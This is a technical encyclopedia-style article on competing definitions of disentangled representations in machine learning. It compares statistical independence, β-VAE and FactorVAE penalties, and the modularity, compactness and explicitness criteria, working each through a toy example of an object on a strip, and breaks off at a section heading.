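# Competing definitions of a disentangled representation

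## What disentangling was meant to achieve

A disentangled representation encodes the factors behind data separately, so that a user can read or change one without disturbing the rest. For a photograph of a car, the factors might include the car's position, its colour and the direction of the light. The idea comes from representation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to describe its input instead of relying on features chosen by engineers. Researchers hoped that disentangled representations would transfer from one task to another, reduce the number of examples that later programs need, and make sense to people. They broadly agreed on this aim but not on the exact condition a representation must satisfy, and the definitions they proposed contradict one another even on very simple cases.

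### Factors, images and codes

A picture shows a single object on a horizontal strip. The object is at one of eight positions (0 to 7) and has one of four hues (0 to 3). The hues are evenly spaced around the colour wheel, so hue 3 is next to hue 0. Position and hue are the *factors of variation*, which are properties of the thing observed that can differ between data points. A graphics program turns a pair of factor values into an image, and this map from factor values to an observation is the *generative process*, g. An *encoder*, f, is a learned map from the image to a short list of numbers. Each number in the list is a *latent variable*, or latent, and the whole list is the *code*. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the scores that researchers use in this field, adopts much the same scheme.

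The two factors are mixed in the pixels. Moving the object to the right changes the pixels where it was and where it now is, and changing its hue alters pixels in the same places. Testing whether an encoder has undone the mixing requires observing how the code responds as the factors change. Most later definitions therefore concern the composed map m(position, hue) = f(g(position, hue)), which runs from the factor values to the code. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) builds its definition on this composition. If g draws the same image for two different settings, no encoder can tell them apart. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so an encoder cannot recover its full orientation from a picture.

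Write p for position and h for hue. Four of the codes that an encoder might produce are these:

| Code | Latents | At p = 5, h = 2 | One step right | One step in hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | p, h | (5, 2) | (6, 2) | (5, 3) |
| Mixed | p + h, p − h | (7, 3) | (8, 4) | (8, 2) |
| Circle | p, cos(πh/2), sin(πh/2) | (5, −1, 0) | (6, −1, 0) | (5, 0, −1) |
| Position-only | p | (5) | (6) | (5) |

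The plain code is what most people picture when they hear "disentangled". The mixed code contains the same information, since half the sum of its latents is p and half their difference is h, but changing either factor changes both latents. The circle code represents hue as a point on a circle, which takes two latents. The position-only code omits hue.

### The wish to separate and keep

*Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009), a monograph on neural networks with many layers, gave an influential early statement of the aim. In an image of a solid object, a small change in position, orientation or lighting alters all the pixel intensities. Bengio called such properties factors of variation because they "can vary separately and often independently", and thought that a machine that captured them, and how they interact to produce the data, would understand that part of the world. For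 most natural images, however, nobody can list the factors. The images that should be labelled "man" form a convoluted region in the space of pixel values, and nobody knows in advance which intermediate descriptions would lead from the pixels to the label. Bengio tentatively hoped that each layer of a deep network would produce a description that separated the factors better than the previous one.

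Three years later, in *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) turned the hope into a recommendation to disentangle as many factors as possible while "discarding as little information about the data as is practical". In an ordinary photograph, light sources, shapes and materials interact, so a shadow across an object can look like an edge where the object has none. They wanted a program to learn to separate the object from its shadow using large amounts of unlabelled data.

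The reason for the second half of that advice is that one set of features often serves several tasks, and its designer can seldom say beforehand which factors each task will need. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) illustrates this with photographs of faces. A program that recognises expressions can ignore identity, even though identity may account for most of the variation in the pixels, while a program that recognises people needs identity and can ignore expression. A representation that encodes the two separately suits either program. If some information must be lost, Bengio and colleagues guessed that the directions of variation least represented in the training data should go first.

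### Invariance, or throwing factors away

Pattern recognition had long pursued a different goal, *invariance*, which means finding features that do not react to changes irrelevant to the task. Bengio and colleagues warned against confusing invariance with disentangling, which aims to preserve the information that invariant features discard.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give the invariant ideal an exact form. They start from a task y, a quantity to predict from the observation x. They measure everything in mutual information, I(a; b), the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A *nuisance* n is a variable that affects x but has no bearing on the task, so that I(y; n) = 0. A code z is *sufficient* if it keeps all that x contains about the task, I(z; y) = I(x; y). It is *minimal* if,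 among sufficient codes, it keeps the least about x, and *invariant* if I(z; n) = 0. For a sufficient code that depends on the nuisance only through x, they prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

Suppose the task is to report the object's position on the strip, and all 32 combinations of position and hue are equally likely. Position is then 3 bits and hue is 2. The plain code holds 5 bits about the image, so by the bound it can hold at most 5 − 3 = 2 bits about the nuisance, and it holds both bits of hue. The position-only code holds 3 bits, so by the bound it can hold no information about hue. The position-only code is ideal for this task by the standard of Achille and Soatto, but a failure by the standard of Bengio and colleagues, because the next user may want the hue.

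Achille and Soatto add to the confusion by also using the word "disentangled" to mean that the latents are statistically independent of each other, a property they want in addition to sufficiency, minimality and invariance. The position-only code has a single latent, so it meets this condition trivially and is disentangled in their sense, even though it omits one of the two factors.

Neuroscience uses a similar word, "untangling", with yet another meaning. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) treat the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. All possible views of one face then form a curved surface. At the retina, the surfaces for two faces are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, so no flat plane can separate them. A flat plane can separate them in the inferotemporal cortex, at the top of the visual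 pathway for objects. Linear classifiers reading about 200 neurons there could identify an object's category despite changes in its position and size, but the same classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, an early visual area.

On the textbook view, the neurons achieve this by invariance, which collapses each surface to a point. DiCarlo and Cox argue that the brain instead flattens the surfaces and lines them up, so that pose, position and size remain available. Untangling therefore keeps information, as disentangling was meant to, but it requires less separation. A linear classifier can use any weighted sum of neurons, and in the mixed code a sum and a difference recover both factors, so that code counts as perfectly untangled.

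### Variational autoencoders and artificial pictures

When researchers set out to build disentangled codes without labels, most of them started from one kind of network, the *variational autoencoder*. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe it as two coupled models. The encoder takes an image x and returns a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually a Gaussian with a mean and a spread for each latent. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and returns a distribution over images, p(x|z), so that it acts as a learned stand-in for g. The designer also fixes a *prior*, p(z), typically a Gaussian with independent coordinates, from which the model assumes the codes to come. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

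E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the average E runs over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another that equals zero only when the two coincide. It penalises the encoder for straying from the prior. The whole expression goes by the name of evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

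Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared six methods that add a penalty to this objective. Their common aim was to make the latents independent over the whole data set. After training, researchers usually take the mean of q(z|x) as the code, which gives an encoder f in the sense used above.

No term in the objective refers to position or hue, so researchers have to check after training whether a latent matches one of them. Early work did this by eye. A numerical score requires the true factor values for every image, which nobody has for ordinary photographs. Researchers therefore tested their methods on synthetic images they had made themselves.

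The standard dataset is *dSprites*, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017). Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, for a total of 737,280 images. (The official description counts colour as a sixth factor, with white as its only value.) The *3D Shapes Dataset* of Burgess and Kim (2018) follows the same plan, with 480,000 images of a solid object in a room. The floor, wall and object each have ten possible hues, and the images also vary in size (eight values), shape and orientation.

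Such datasets made large comparisons possible. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven of them and found no sign that more disentangled representations let a later program learn from fewer examples, one of the main benefits researchers had hoped for. Carbonneau and colleagues cite other work that did find this benefit, so it remains disputed.

The artificial data sets also settle by design what the factors are and whether they are statistically independent, both of which are difficult questions. The factors are the settings of the graphics program, and they are independent in a data set that contains each combination once.

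### The questions left open

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that they had stated a goal without a criterion. They wrote that the question of how to translate disentangling into something a network can train on "remains clearly open". In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) came closer to a test when he informally suggested that a simple map, such as a linear one, should predict a factor from a few elements of the code. This excludes the position-only code, but it doesn't specify how many elements count as "a few", so a lenient reader could accept the other three codes.

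Five years later, researchers still had no agreed definition. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, found "most authors preferring to avoid explicit definitions" and the rest giving definitions that conflicted. Locatello and colleagues saw "no single formalized notion of disentanglement (yet)", and Higgins and colleagues "no generally agreed-upon definition". Kingma and Welling described the research as a quest for "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors of variation", which seems to assume that one set of factors would have all four properties. The lack of agreement carried over to the scores that researchers devised in the meantime, which do not always identify the same codes as disentangled, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

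Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a factor. A graphics program with one dial for p + h and another for p − h could draw the same 32 pictures of the strip, although some dial settings would give no picture. Relative to those dials, the mixed code is disentangled and the plain code is entangled. Carbonneau and colleagues leave the choice of factors to the application. Two later approaches try to base it on the world, one using the symmetry group of the transformations that the world allows, and the other using causal interventions, meaning what happens when someone sets a single variable from outside.

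Researchers also differ on whether a factor should occupy one latent or several. The step from hue 3 to hue 0 is as small as any other on the colour wheel, but in the plain code the latent jumps from 3 back to 0. In the circle code, all four steps have the same length. Ridgeway and Mozer make this point about an object's orientation, which they would encode as a sine and a cosine. They add that requiring the smallest possible code can trap training in poor solutions. A factor as complicated as facial expression is also unlikely to fit on one axis. However, a code with one latent per factor is easier to interpret. The definitions that ask for one factor per dimension address this conflict by splitting the requirement into modularity, compactness and explicitness.

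If a factor may have several latents, their axes may not be unique. For example, a position on a plane can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by coordinates along the two diagonals. Much of the earlier work aimed to line up each axis with a generative factor, whereas Higgins and colleagues accept any rotation of the axes for position. That seems harmless as long as the rotation involves only the position latents. But the mixed code, which blends position with hue, is also a rotation of the plain one, up to scale and a flip. We can therefore tell which rotations are acceptable only if we already know which latents belong together.

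The last question is whether the factors must be independent. Bengio's 2009 phrase was "often independently". In their review, Bengio and colleagues write that factors tend to change independently of each other, but their list of useful assumptions about the world includes a hierarchy, in which some concepts are defined through others, and simple, typically linear dependencies among high-level factors. If "independent" has its statistical meaning, these statements conflict. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a collection of fruit pictures, in which type and colour are different properties but colour depends on type. An encoder with one latent for each will produce latents that also depend on each other. The oldest formal definition requires the latent variables to be statistically independent, so an encoder that meets it cannot simply output type and colour.

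## Statistical independence of the latent variables

The latents z₁, …, z_d of a code are *statistically independent* when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions:

p(z₁, …, z_d) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d).

When latent variables are statistically independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Researchers in neuroscience, neural networks and signal processing wanted this property for different reasons before anyone spoke of disentangling.

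### Factorial codes and hidden sources

Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, were thinking about how an animal learns what predicts a reward. To judge whether an event predicts food, the animal must know how often the event happens anyway. It cannot count every possible event, since 20 yes-or-no variables already have about a million combinations. If the variables are independent, 20 probabilities are enough. When one thing in ten is red and one in five is moving, one in fifty is red and moving. A code with this property is a *factorial code*. Barlow and colleagues looked for one among the reversible codes, which lose no information, by minimising the sum of the entropies of the code's elements. (The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits needed to record its value.)

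Barlow originally thought that the brain recodes its input partly to save neurons. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) dropped this idea because about two million fibres leave the human eyes, while the first visual area of the cortex has around a billion neurons. He kept the argument from probabilities but expected a fully factorial code to be exceedingly difficult to build for a whole sensory system, and concluded that dependences between elements should "either be absent, or easily obtained". This weaker requirement would allow latents that depend on each other in a known way.

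Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way for neural networks to learn factorial codes. Each unit of the code has a predictor, a small network that receives the outputs of all the other units and estimates this one. The predictors train to reduce the total squared error

½ Σ (Pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the output of unit i, Pᵢ is the estimate, and the sum runs over all units and inputs. In Schmidhuber's preferred version, the units train to increase the same quantity, so each comes to carry information that the others lack. Schmidhuber conjectured that a binary factorial code maximises this error whenever such a code exists, but could justify the conjecture only in special cases.

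The predictors have to be non-linear. Suppose a third unit is on exactly when one of the first two is on and the other is off. If the first two are independent and each is on half the time, every pair of units is independent and linear predictors detect no dependence, although any two units determine the third.

Schmidhuber listed several advantages of factorial codes, including faster supervised learning and the use of as few units as possible. The advantage closest to disentangling concerns images of several objects whose positions vary independently. Neighbouring pixels of one object change together, so a factorial code cannot assign them to separate units and would have to represent each object's position instead. By this reasoning, a search for independent variables should lead from the pixels to the factors that produced them.

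Researchers in signal processing used independence to recover mixed sources. When two microphones record two speakers, each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined independent component analysis (ICA) as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the resulting components. The older principal component analysis (PCA) only removes correlations. Uncorrelated components of equal variance stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so removing correlations is not enough to identify the voices. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, explain that the stronger condition of independence removes this ambiguity. Barlow considered independence useful in itself, whereas ICA uses it as evidence of which sources are the real ones.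 Later work on disentangling also used independence to identify sources, but this works only under conditions that neural networks do not meet.

### Total correlation

The usual measure of how far a code is from independence is its *total correlation*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides of the definition:

TC(z) = KL( p(z) ‖ p(z₁) × … × p(z_d) ).

The total correlation of the latents is zero exactly when they are independent. For discrete latents, it equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole code, H(z₁) + … + H(z_d) − H(z). Every reversible code has the same entropy as its input, so the sum of separate entropies that Barlow and colleagues minimised differs from the total correlation only by a constant.

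For the four codes of the object on a strip, with all 32 combinations of position and hue equally likely, the values in bits are these:

| Code | Entropies of the latents | Entropy of the code | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 + 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3.33 + 3.33 | 5 | 1.66 |
| Circle | 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Position-only | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The mixed code fails because its latents constrain each other. If p + h is 10, the object must be at position 7 with hue 3, so p − h must be 4. The circle code fails although its cosine and sine are uncorrelated, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1 or −1. Independence therefore rules out a sensible way of encoding one factor in two latents. The position-only code passes although it omits hue, which is why everyone who uses independence also requires the code to preserve information. Schmidhuber listed invertibility as a separate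 criterion, and in a variational autoencoder the reconstruction term encourages the code to preserve information.

### Independence as a training penalty

In a variational autoencoder, the distribution q(z|x) for a single image usually has independent coordinates, but this does not make the latents independent across a data set. Suppose there are two images, with codes scattered tightly around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Within each cloud the coordinates are independent, but over both images the first latent reveals the second. The distribution that matters is the encoder's output averaged over the N images in the data,

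q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z|xᵢ),

which researchers call the *aggregated posterior*. Drawing from it means picking an image at random and then drawing a code for that image.

One widely used method, the β-VAE, penalises dependence in q(z) indirectly. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) borrowed redundancy reduction and statistical independence from neuroscience as constraints on a variational autoencoder. A year later, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, aimed at a factorised representation of the "independent data generative factors" of the world. The β-VAE maximises

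E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

averaged over the data, with β greater than 1. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary objective. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), a larger β narrows the capacity of the code and encourages the latents to factorise.

Splitting the penalty in two steps shows where independence enters. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use the first step. Averaged over the data, the divergence is the sum of two terms:

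KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z).

The mutual information I(x; z) is the amount that a code reveals about its image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, then split the other term. Because the prior p(z) has independent coordinates,

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)),

where TC(z) is the total correlation of q(z), and the last sum measures how far each latent on its own strays from its prior. The β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. It therefore penalises dependence between latents, but it also penalises information about the image, and Kim and Mnih blame this for the poor reconstructions that a high β produces.

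Their own method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary objective and subtracts γ TC(z), with a weight γ that the designer chooses. Calculating q(z) exactly would take a pass through the whole data set, so Kim and Mnih estimate the total correlation with a second network, in four steps:

1. They draw a batch of codes from q(z).
2. They make a second batch by shuffling each latent separately among the images, which breaks the dependence between latents but preserves the distribution of each.
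3. They train the second network, a discriminator, to output the probability D(z) that a code comes from the unshuffled batch.
4. They average log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over the unshuffled codes and use the result as the estimate.

The estimate is zero when the discriminator can do no better than chance. This setup resembles Schmidhuber's, in which units are trained against predictors, but it uses one discriminator instead of many predictors.

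Chen and colleagues proposed β-TCVAE, which multiplies only the total correlation by β and estimates it from the batch without a second network. The ordinary VAE objective already includes the total correlation with weight 1, and FactorVAE adds it again with weight γ, so FactorVAE has the same objective as β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ.

Chen and colleagues credited the success of β-VAE to the total-correlation term. They noted that earlier work offered no strong evidence linking factorial codes to disentanglement, and their own experiments provided some. On dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, β-TCVAE consistently got better disentanglement scores than β-VAE at higher values of β, and dropping the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. But they had sampled the factors of these images independently, so the test favoured a method that encourages independent latent variables.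 *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) breaks the total-correlation term down further, into dependences within and between groups of latents, to find the implicit preferences of β-TCVAE.

These penalties apply to codes that include the encoder's noise, but people normally use the mean of q(z|x) after training. A network can therefore satisfy the definition during training and still produce dependent latents in use. Suppose two latents both have mean 0.1s, where s is a property of the image with a standard Gaussian distribution, and each has independent noise with variance 0.99. The noisy latents have a correlation of only 0.01, but their means are perfectly correlated. Locatello and colleagues measured total correlation by fitting Gaussians to both kinds of code. As the penalties grew stronger, the total correlation of the noisy codes generally fell while that of the means generally rose. The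 exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

Kim and Mnih defined disentanglement as a change in one latent corresponding to a change in one factor, not as independence between latents. They concluded that the latents should be independent by also assuming that the factors vary independently, which is false for factors such as the type and colour of fruit. Even under this assumption, they called low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for disentanglement. An encoder that ignores the image and always returns the prior has zero total correlation but produces a useless code. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, concluded that methods that encourage independent latents conflate independence with disentanglement.

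### Independent latents that mix the factors

A reconstruction requirement excludes the encoder that ignores its input. It does not exclude a code that preserves everything and still mixes the factors. Let s₁ and s₂ be two independent factors, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to obtain the latents

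z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The density depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation preserves (z₁² + z₂² = s₁² + s₂²), so the new latents are also two independent standard Gaussians, with a total correlation of zero. But raising s₁ by 1 raises both latents by about 0.71, and each latent carries half a bit of information about each factor. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) uses rotation as its example of an entangled code from which a decoder can recover every factor.

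Replacing total correlation with a better measure of independence would not help. The rotated and unrotated codes have exactly the same distribution, so any condition on the distribution of the latents alone holds for both or for neither. Entanglement is a relation between the latents and the factors, and the definition of independence does not involve the factors.

ICA avoids the problem by assuming that the mixing is linear and that at most one source is Gaussian. For example, two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation they fill a diamond, in which an extreme value of one latent forces the other towards zero, so a test for independence can detect the rotation. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) explores how far the independence condition can be loosened. If the value of one source may affect the spread of another but not its average,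 the sources can be unidentifiable even when they are non-Gaussian.

Neural networks can also apply non-linear maps, which can hide the rotation for other distributions. Locatello and colleagues proved this for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. They replace each factor by its percentile, convert the percentiles to standard Gaussian values, rotate those, and then reverse the first two conversions. For example, two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 might have the values 0.9 and 0.5. Their Gaussian equivalents are 1.28 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.82. If the first factor drops to 0.5, both latents drop to 0.5. Over the data set, the new latents are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, like the factors. Any rotation that mixes every coordinate into every other would work, so infinitely many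 such codes exist.

A simpler version of the same construction works for the strip. The first latent is the remainder of p + 2h on division by 8, and the second is the remainder of p + h on division by 4. Each of the 32 combinations of position and hue has a different pair of values, so the code loses no information, and its latents are independent and uniform. At p = 5, h = 2 the code is (1, 3). Moving one step right changes it to (2, 0), and moving one step in hue instead changes it to (3, 0). Both latents therefore depend on both factors, even though the total correlation is zero.

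This severely limits learning without labels. One graphics program could take the original factors as its settings, and another could take the mixed ones. The second program unmixes its settings before drawing, so both produce the same images with the same frequencies. A method given only images cannot determine which program made them, and a code that is disentangled relative to one program's settings is entangled relative to the other's. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinitely many images would not help, because the two distributions are identical. Researchers in non-linear ICA had known similar results since 1999. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction of fully entangled alternatives.

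### How the encoder's noise breaks the tie

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data and does not determine what a particular network will do with particular images. The *Commentary* accepts that some models may naturally settle on the true factors, because real data have structure that the theorem does not take into account. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found one reason why this happens. They confirmed that rotating the latents does not change the variational autoencoder's objective if the prior is a standard Gaussian and the encoder may return any Gaussian. In practice, however, designers break this symmetry when, for convenience, they give each latent its own variance but allow no correlations between the noise in different latents.

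The encoder's noise damages the reconstructed image, and the damage is worse when the noisy latent has a strong effect on the pixels. The network cannot simply remove the noise, because the divergence from the prior charges for precision. It has to distribute a limited budget of precision among the latents. In the example that Rolínek and colleagues work through, a decoder turns latents x and y into three pixel values, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise has variances σₓ² and σᵧ², the expected squared error is

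(4² + 3² + 5²)σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

Holding the product σₓ²σᵧ² at 1 fixes the budget. The error is then smallest when x has much less noise than y, with a minimum of 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, both latents affect the pixels strongly. The error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², and its minimum is about 52.4. The rotated code carries the same information with more than twice the error, so training moves away from it. If the noise could be correlated across latents, it could rotate with the code and the error would stay the same.

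Rolínek and colleagues proved a general version for networks in which each latent is either precise or switched off, a state that their networks reached early in training. At the optimum of a simplified form of the training problem, small changes in different latents alter the image in perpendicular directions, as in a local form of PCA. They tested the explanation by allowing arbitrary correlations in the noise of a β-VAE. Its average disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise.

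This experiment weakens the claim that total correlation alone explains the success of β-VAE. Both versions penalise dependence in q(z), but only the one with uncorrelated noise does much better than a plain autoencoder. Rolínek and colleagues note that the mechanism does not directly encourage independent latents, and they see a role for added penalties that do. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE also use uncorrelated noise, so their results are compatible with the penalty encouraging independent latents while the noise determines the rotation.

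The rotation this mechanism selects may not match the factors. In the worked example, turning the axes about 5 degrees away from x and y lowers the error further, from 24.5 to about 23.2, because x and y do not affect the pixels in exactly perpendicular directions. If x and y were the true factors, the network would reach its lowest error by mixing them slightly. The mechanism also works only when the factors have effects of different sizes. For a round blob on a plain background, a small step right and a small step up change the pixels by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions, so the noise does not favor horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones.

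Roth and colleagues accept both that unsupervised disentangling is impossible in general and that the built-in biases of common autoencoders make it work in practice, although a score of 0.33 on simple artificial images is a modest success. The noise argument supports a method that sometimes works, but it does not fix the definition, because the rotated Gaussian code is still perfectly independent, whatever a given network would learn. Adding the network's bias to the definition would make disentanglement depend on how strongly each factor affects the pixels. Redrawing the strip in more vivid colours could then change which code counts as disentangled, even though the factors would still be position and hue.

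## One factor per dimension: modularity, compactness and explicitness

Statistical independence fails as a definition because it does not involve the factors. A direct fix is to compare each dimension of the code with each factor and require one factor per dimension. Researchers have interpreted this requirement in two ways, and some codes satisfy only one of them.

### Two readings of the requirement

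In one version of the definition, a change in one latent corresponds to a change in one factor. Kim and Mnih use this version, which they credit to the review by Bengio and colleagues. In the other, a change in one factor leads to a change in one latent. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, attribute this version to Kumar and colleagues and to Locatello and colleagues.

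Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, show the difference with pictures of rectangles, whose factors are length x and width y. In the code (x, x², y, y³), each latent reflects one factor, so Kim and Mnih's version holds. But lengthening the rectangle changes two latents, so the other version fails. A code with a single latent that mixes length and width fails Kim and Mnih's version but satisfies the other, because a change in either factor can only change that one latent.

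Both cases can occur on the strip. The circle code resembles the code for rectangles: each latent depends on one factor, but a step in hue changes both the cosine and the sine. For the opposite case, let the only latent be 4p + h, which takes a different value from 0 to 31 for each picture. Changing either factor changes only this latent, but raising the latent from 23 to 24 moves the object from position 5 to position 6 and changes the hue from 3 to 0.

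Taken literally, "a change in one latent" can be impossible. In the code (x, x², y, y³), changing x but not x² produces a code that belongs to no rectangle. For an encoder, the phrase is better read as meaning that each latent depends on only one factor. With a decoder, an experimenter can change latents one at a time and look at the resulting pictures. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, define two conditions for this. A latent is *consistent* with a factor if fixing the latent keeps the factor fixed while the other latents vary. It is *restricted* to a factor if changing only that latent changes no other factor.

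A single latent can meet one condition without the other. Suppose the first latent on the strip is p and the second is the remainder when h − p is divided by 4, so p = 5 and h = 2 give the code (5, 1). Fixing the first latent fixes the position, so it is consistent with position. But changing the code to (6, 1) moves the object and also changes its hue from 2 to 3, so the first latent is not restricted to position. Shu and colleagues prove that if every latent in a code is consistent with its own factor, then every latent is also restricted to its own factor, and vice versa.

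### Three criteria and two vocabularies

In 2018 two pairs of researchers independently replaced the single phrase with three criteria. They kept both readings as separate requirements and added a third, that the code must preserve the factors. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, and Ridgeway and Mozer chose different names:

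| Requirement | Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent carries information about at most one factor | Modularity | Disentanglement |
| One latent, or only a few, carry each factor | Compactness | Completeness |
| The code determines every factor | Explicitness | Informativeness |

Eastwood and Williams use "disentanglement" for one of the three criteria, although most researchers use it for the whole aim. Carbonneau and colleagues adopt Ridgeway and Mozer's names, which avoid this ambiguity. The names in the last row differ slightly in meaning, because Ridgeway and Mozer want a simple map, such as a linear one, to recover the factors, while Eastwood and Williams also allow complicated maps.

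Eastwood and Williams train a predictor for each factor and record how much each latent contributes to the prediction. These contributions form a matrix with one row per latent and one column per factor. Modularity means that no row has more than one non-zero entry. Compactness, in its strict form, means that each column has exactly one non-zero entry. In the ideal case, the latents are the factors themselves, possibly reordered and rescaled. A code with more latents than factors can also be ideal if the extra latents are "dead", meaning that they contribute to no prediction.

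### Modularity as a number

Ridgeway and Mozer make "at most one factor" exact with mutual information. Let m(i, f) be the number of bits that latent i gives about factor f, let θᵢ be the largest of these values for that latent, and let N be the number of factors. The latent's deviation from perfect modularity is

δᵢ = Σ m(i, f)² / (θᵢ² (N − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. The latent's score is 1 − δᵢ, and the code's score is the average over latents.

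Suppose a latent carries 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 bits of information about three factors. Its deviation is (0.01 + 0.01)/(0.64 × 2), or about 0.016, so it scores about 0.98. A latent with 0.5, 0.5 and 0 bits has a deviation of 0.25/(0.25 × 2) and scores 0.5. Without the third factor, the same latent would score 0, so the 0.5 comes entirely from ignoring that factor. Because the score depends only on proportions, a latent with 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 bits also scores about 0.98, although it carries almost no information about any factor. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore measure explicitness as well.

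Eastwood and Williams instead subtract the entropy of the proportions, using logarithms to base N, from 1. For the same figures, this gives 0.42 for the latent with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.37 for the one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both formulas give 1 to a latent that serves one factor and 0 to a latent that serves all factors equally, but their scores differ widely in between. Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to the entropy because many tiny contributions add up. With eleven factors, a latent with proportions of 0.8 for one factor and 0.02 for each of the others scores only 0.6, whereas Ridgeway and Mozer's formula would give it more than 0.99.

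A more serious difficulty is that mutual information with one factor at a time can miss mixing altogether, because a latent can depend on two factors while carrying information about only one or neither. In the strip's code of remainders (p + 2h divided by 8, and p + h divided by 4), each latent depends on both factors. The first latent, taken alone, carries 1 bit about position (whether it is odd or even) and none about hue, so its modularity score is a perfect 1, even though every step in hue changes it. The second carries no information about either factor taken separately, so the formula divides zero by zero. Explicitness does exclude this code, because no straight line separates the codes for hue 0 from the rest.

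### Codes that meet only some of the criteria

Ridgeway and Mozer drew sixteen sample codes to compare the criteria with intuition. Each has two latents and encodes either two binary factors or one factor with four values. They count a code as explicit if, for every value of a factor, a straight line can separate the codes with that value from all the others. Five of the codes are enough to show that the criteria are distinct:

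| What the code does | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each of two binary factors its own latent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixes two binary factors across both latents | No | No | Yes |
| Puts two binary factors on the same latent | No | Yes | For one factor |
| Puts a four-valued factor on one latent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses two latents for a four-valued factor | Yes | No | Yes |

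The code that mixes two factors across both latents resembles the mixed code on the strip. A linear rule recovers each factor, so explicitness alone does not distinguish this code from one with a separate latent for each factor. In the code with two factors on one latent, the four combinations lie in a row. A single cut separates the values of one factor, but no single cut separates the values of the other. The code contains full information about both factors, 1 bit each, but a linear rule can recover only one of them.

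Eight of the sixteen codes are noisy copies of the other eight. The noise makes neighbouring groups of points overlap, and none of the noisy codes is explicit, but their modularity and compactness stay the same. A code can therefore fail to be explicit either because information is missing or because extracting it takes too much computation. Later work separated these two failures.

### The dispute over compactness

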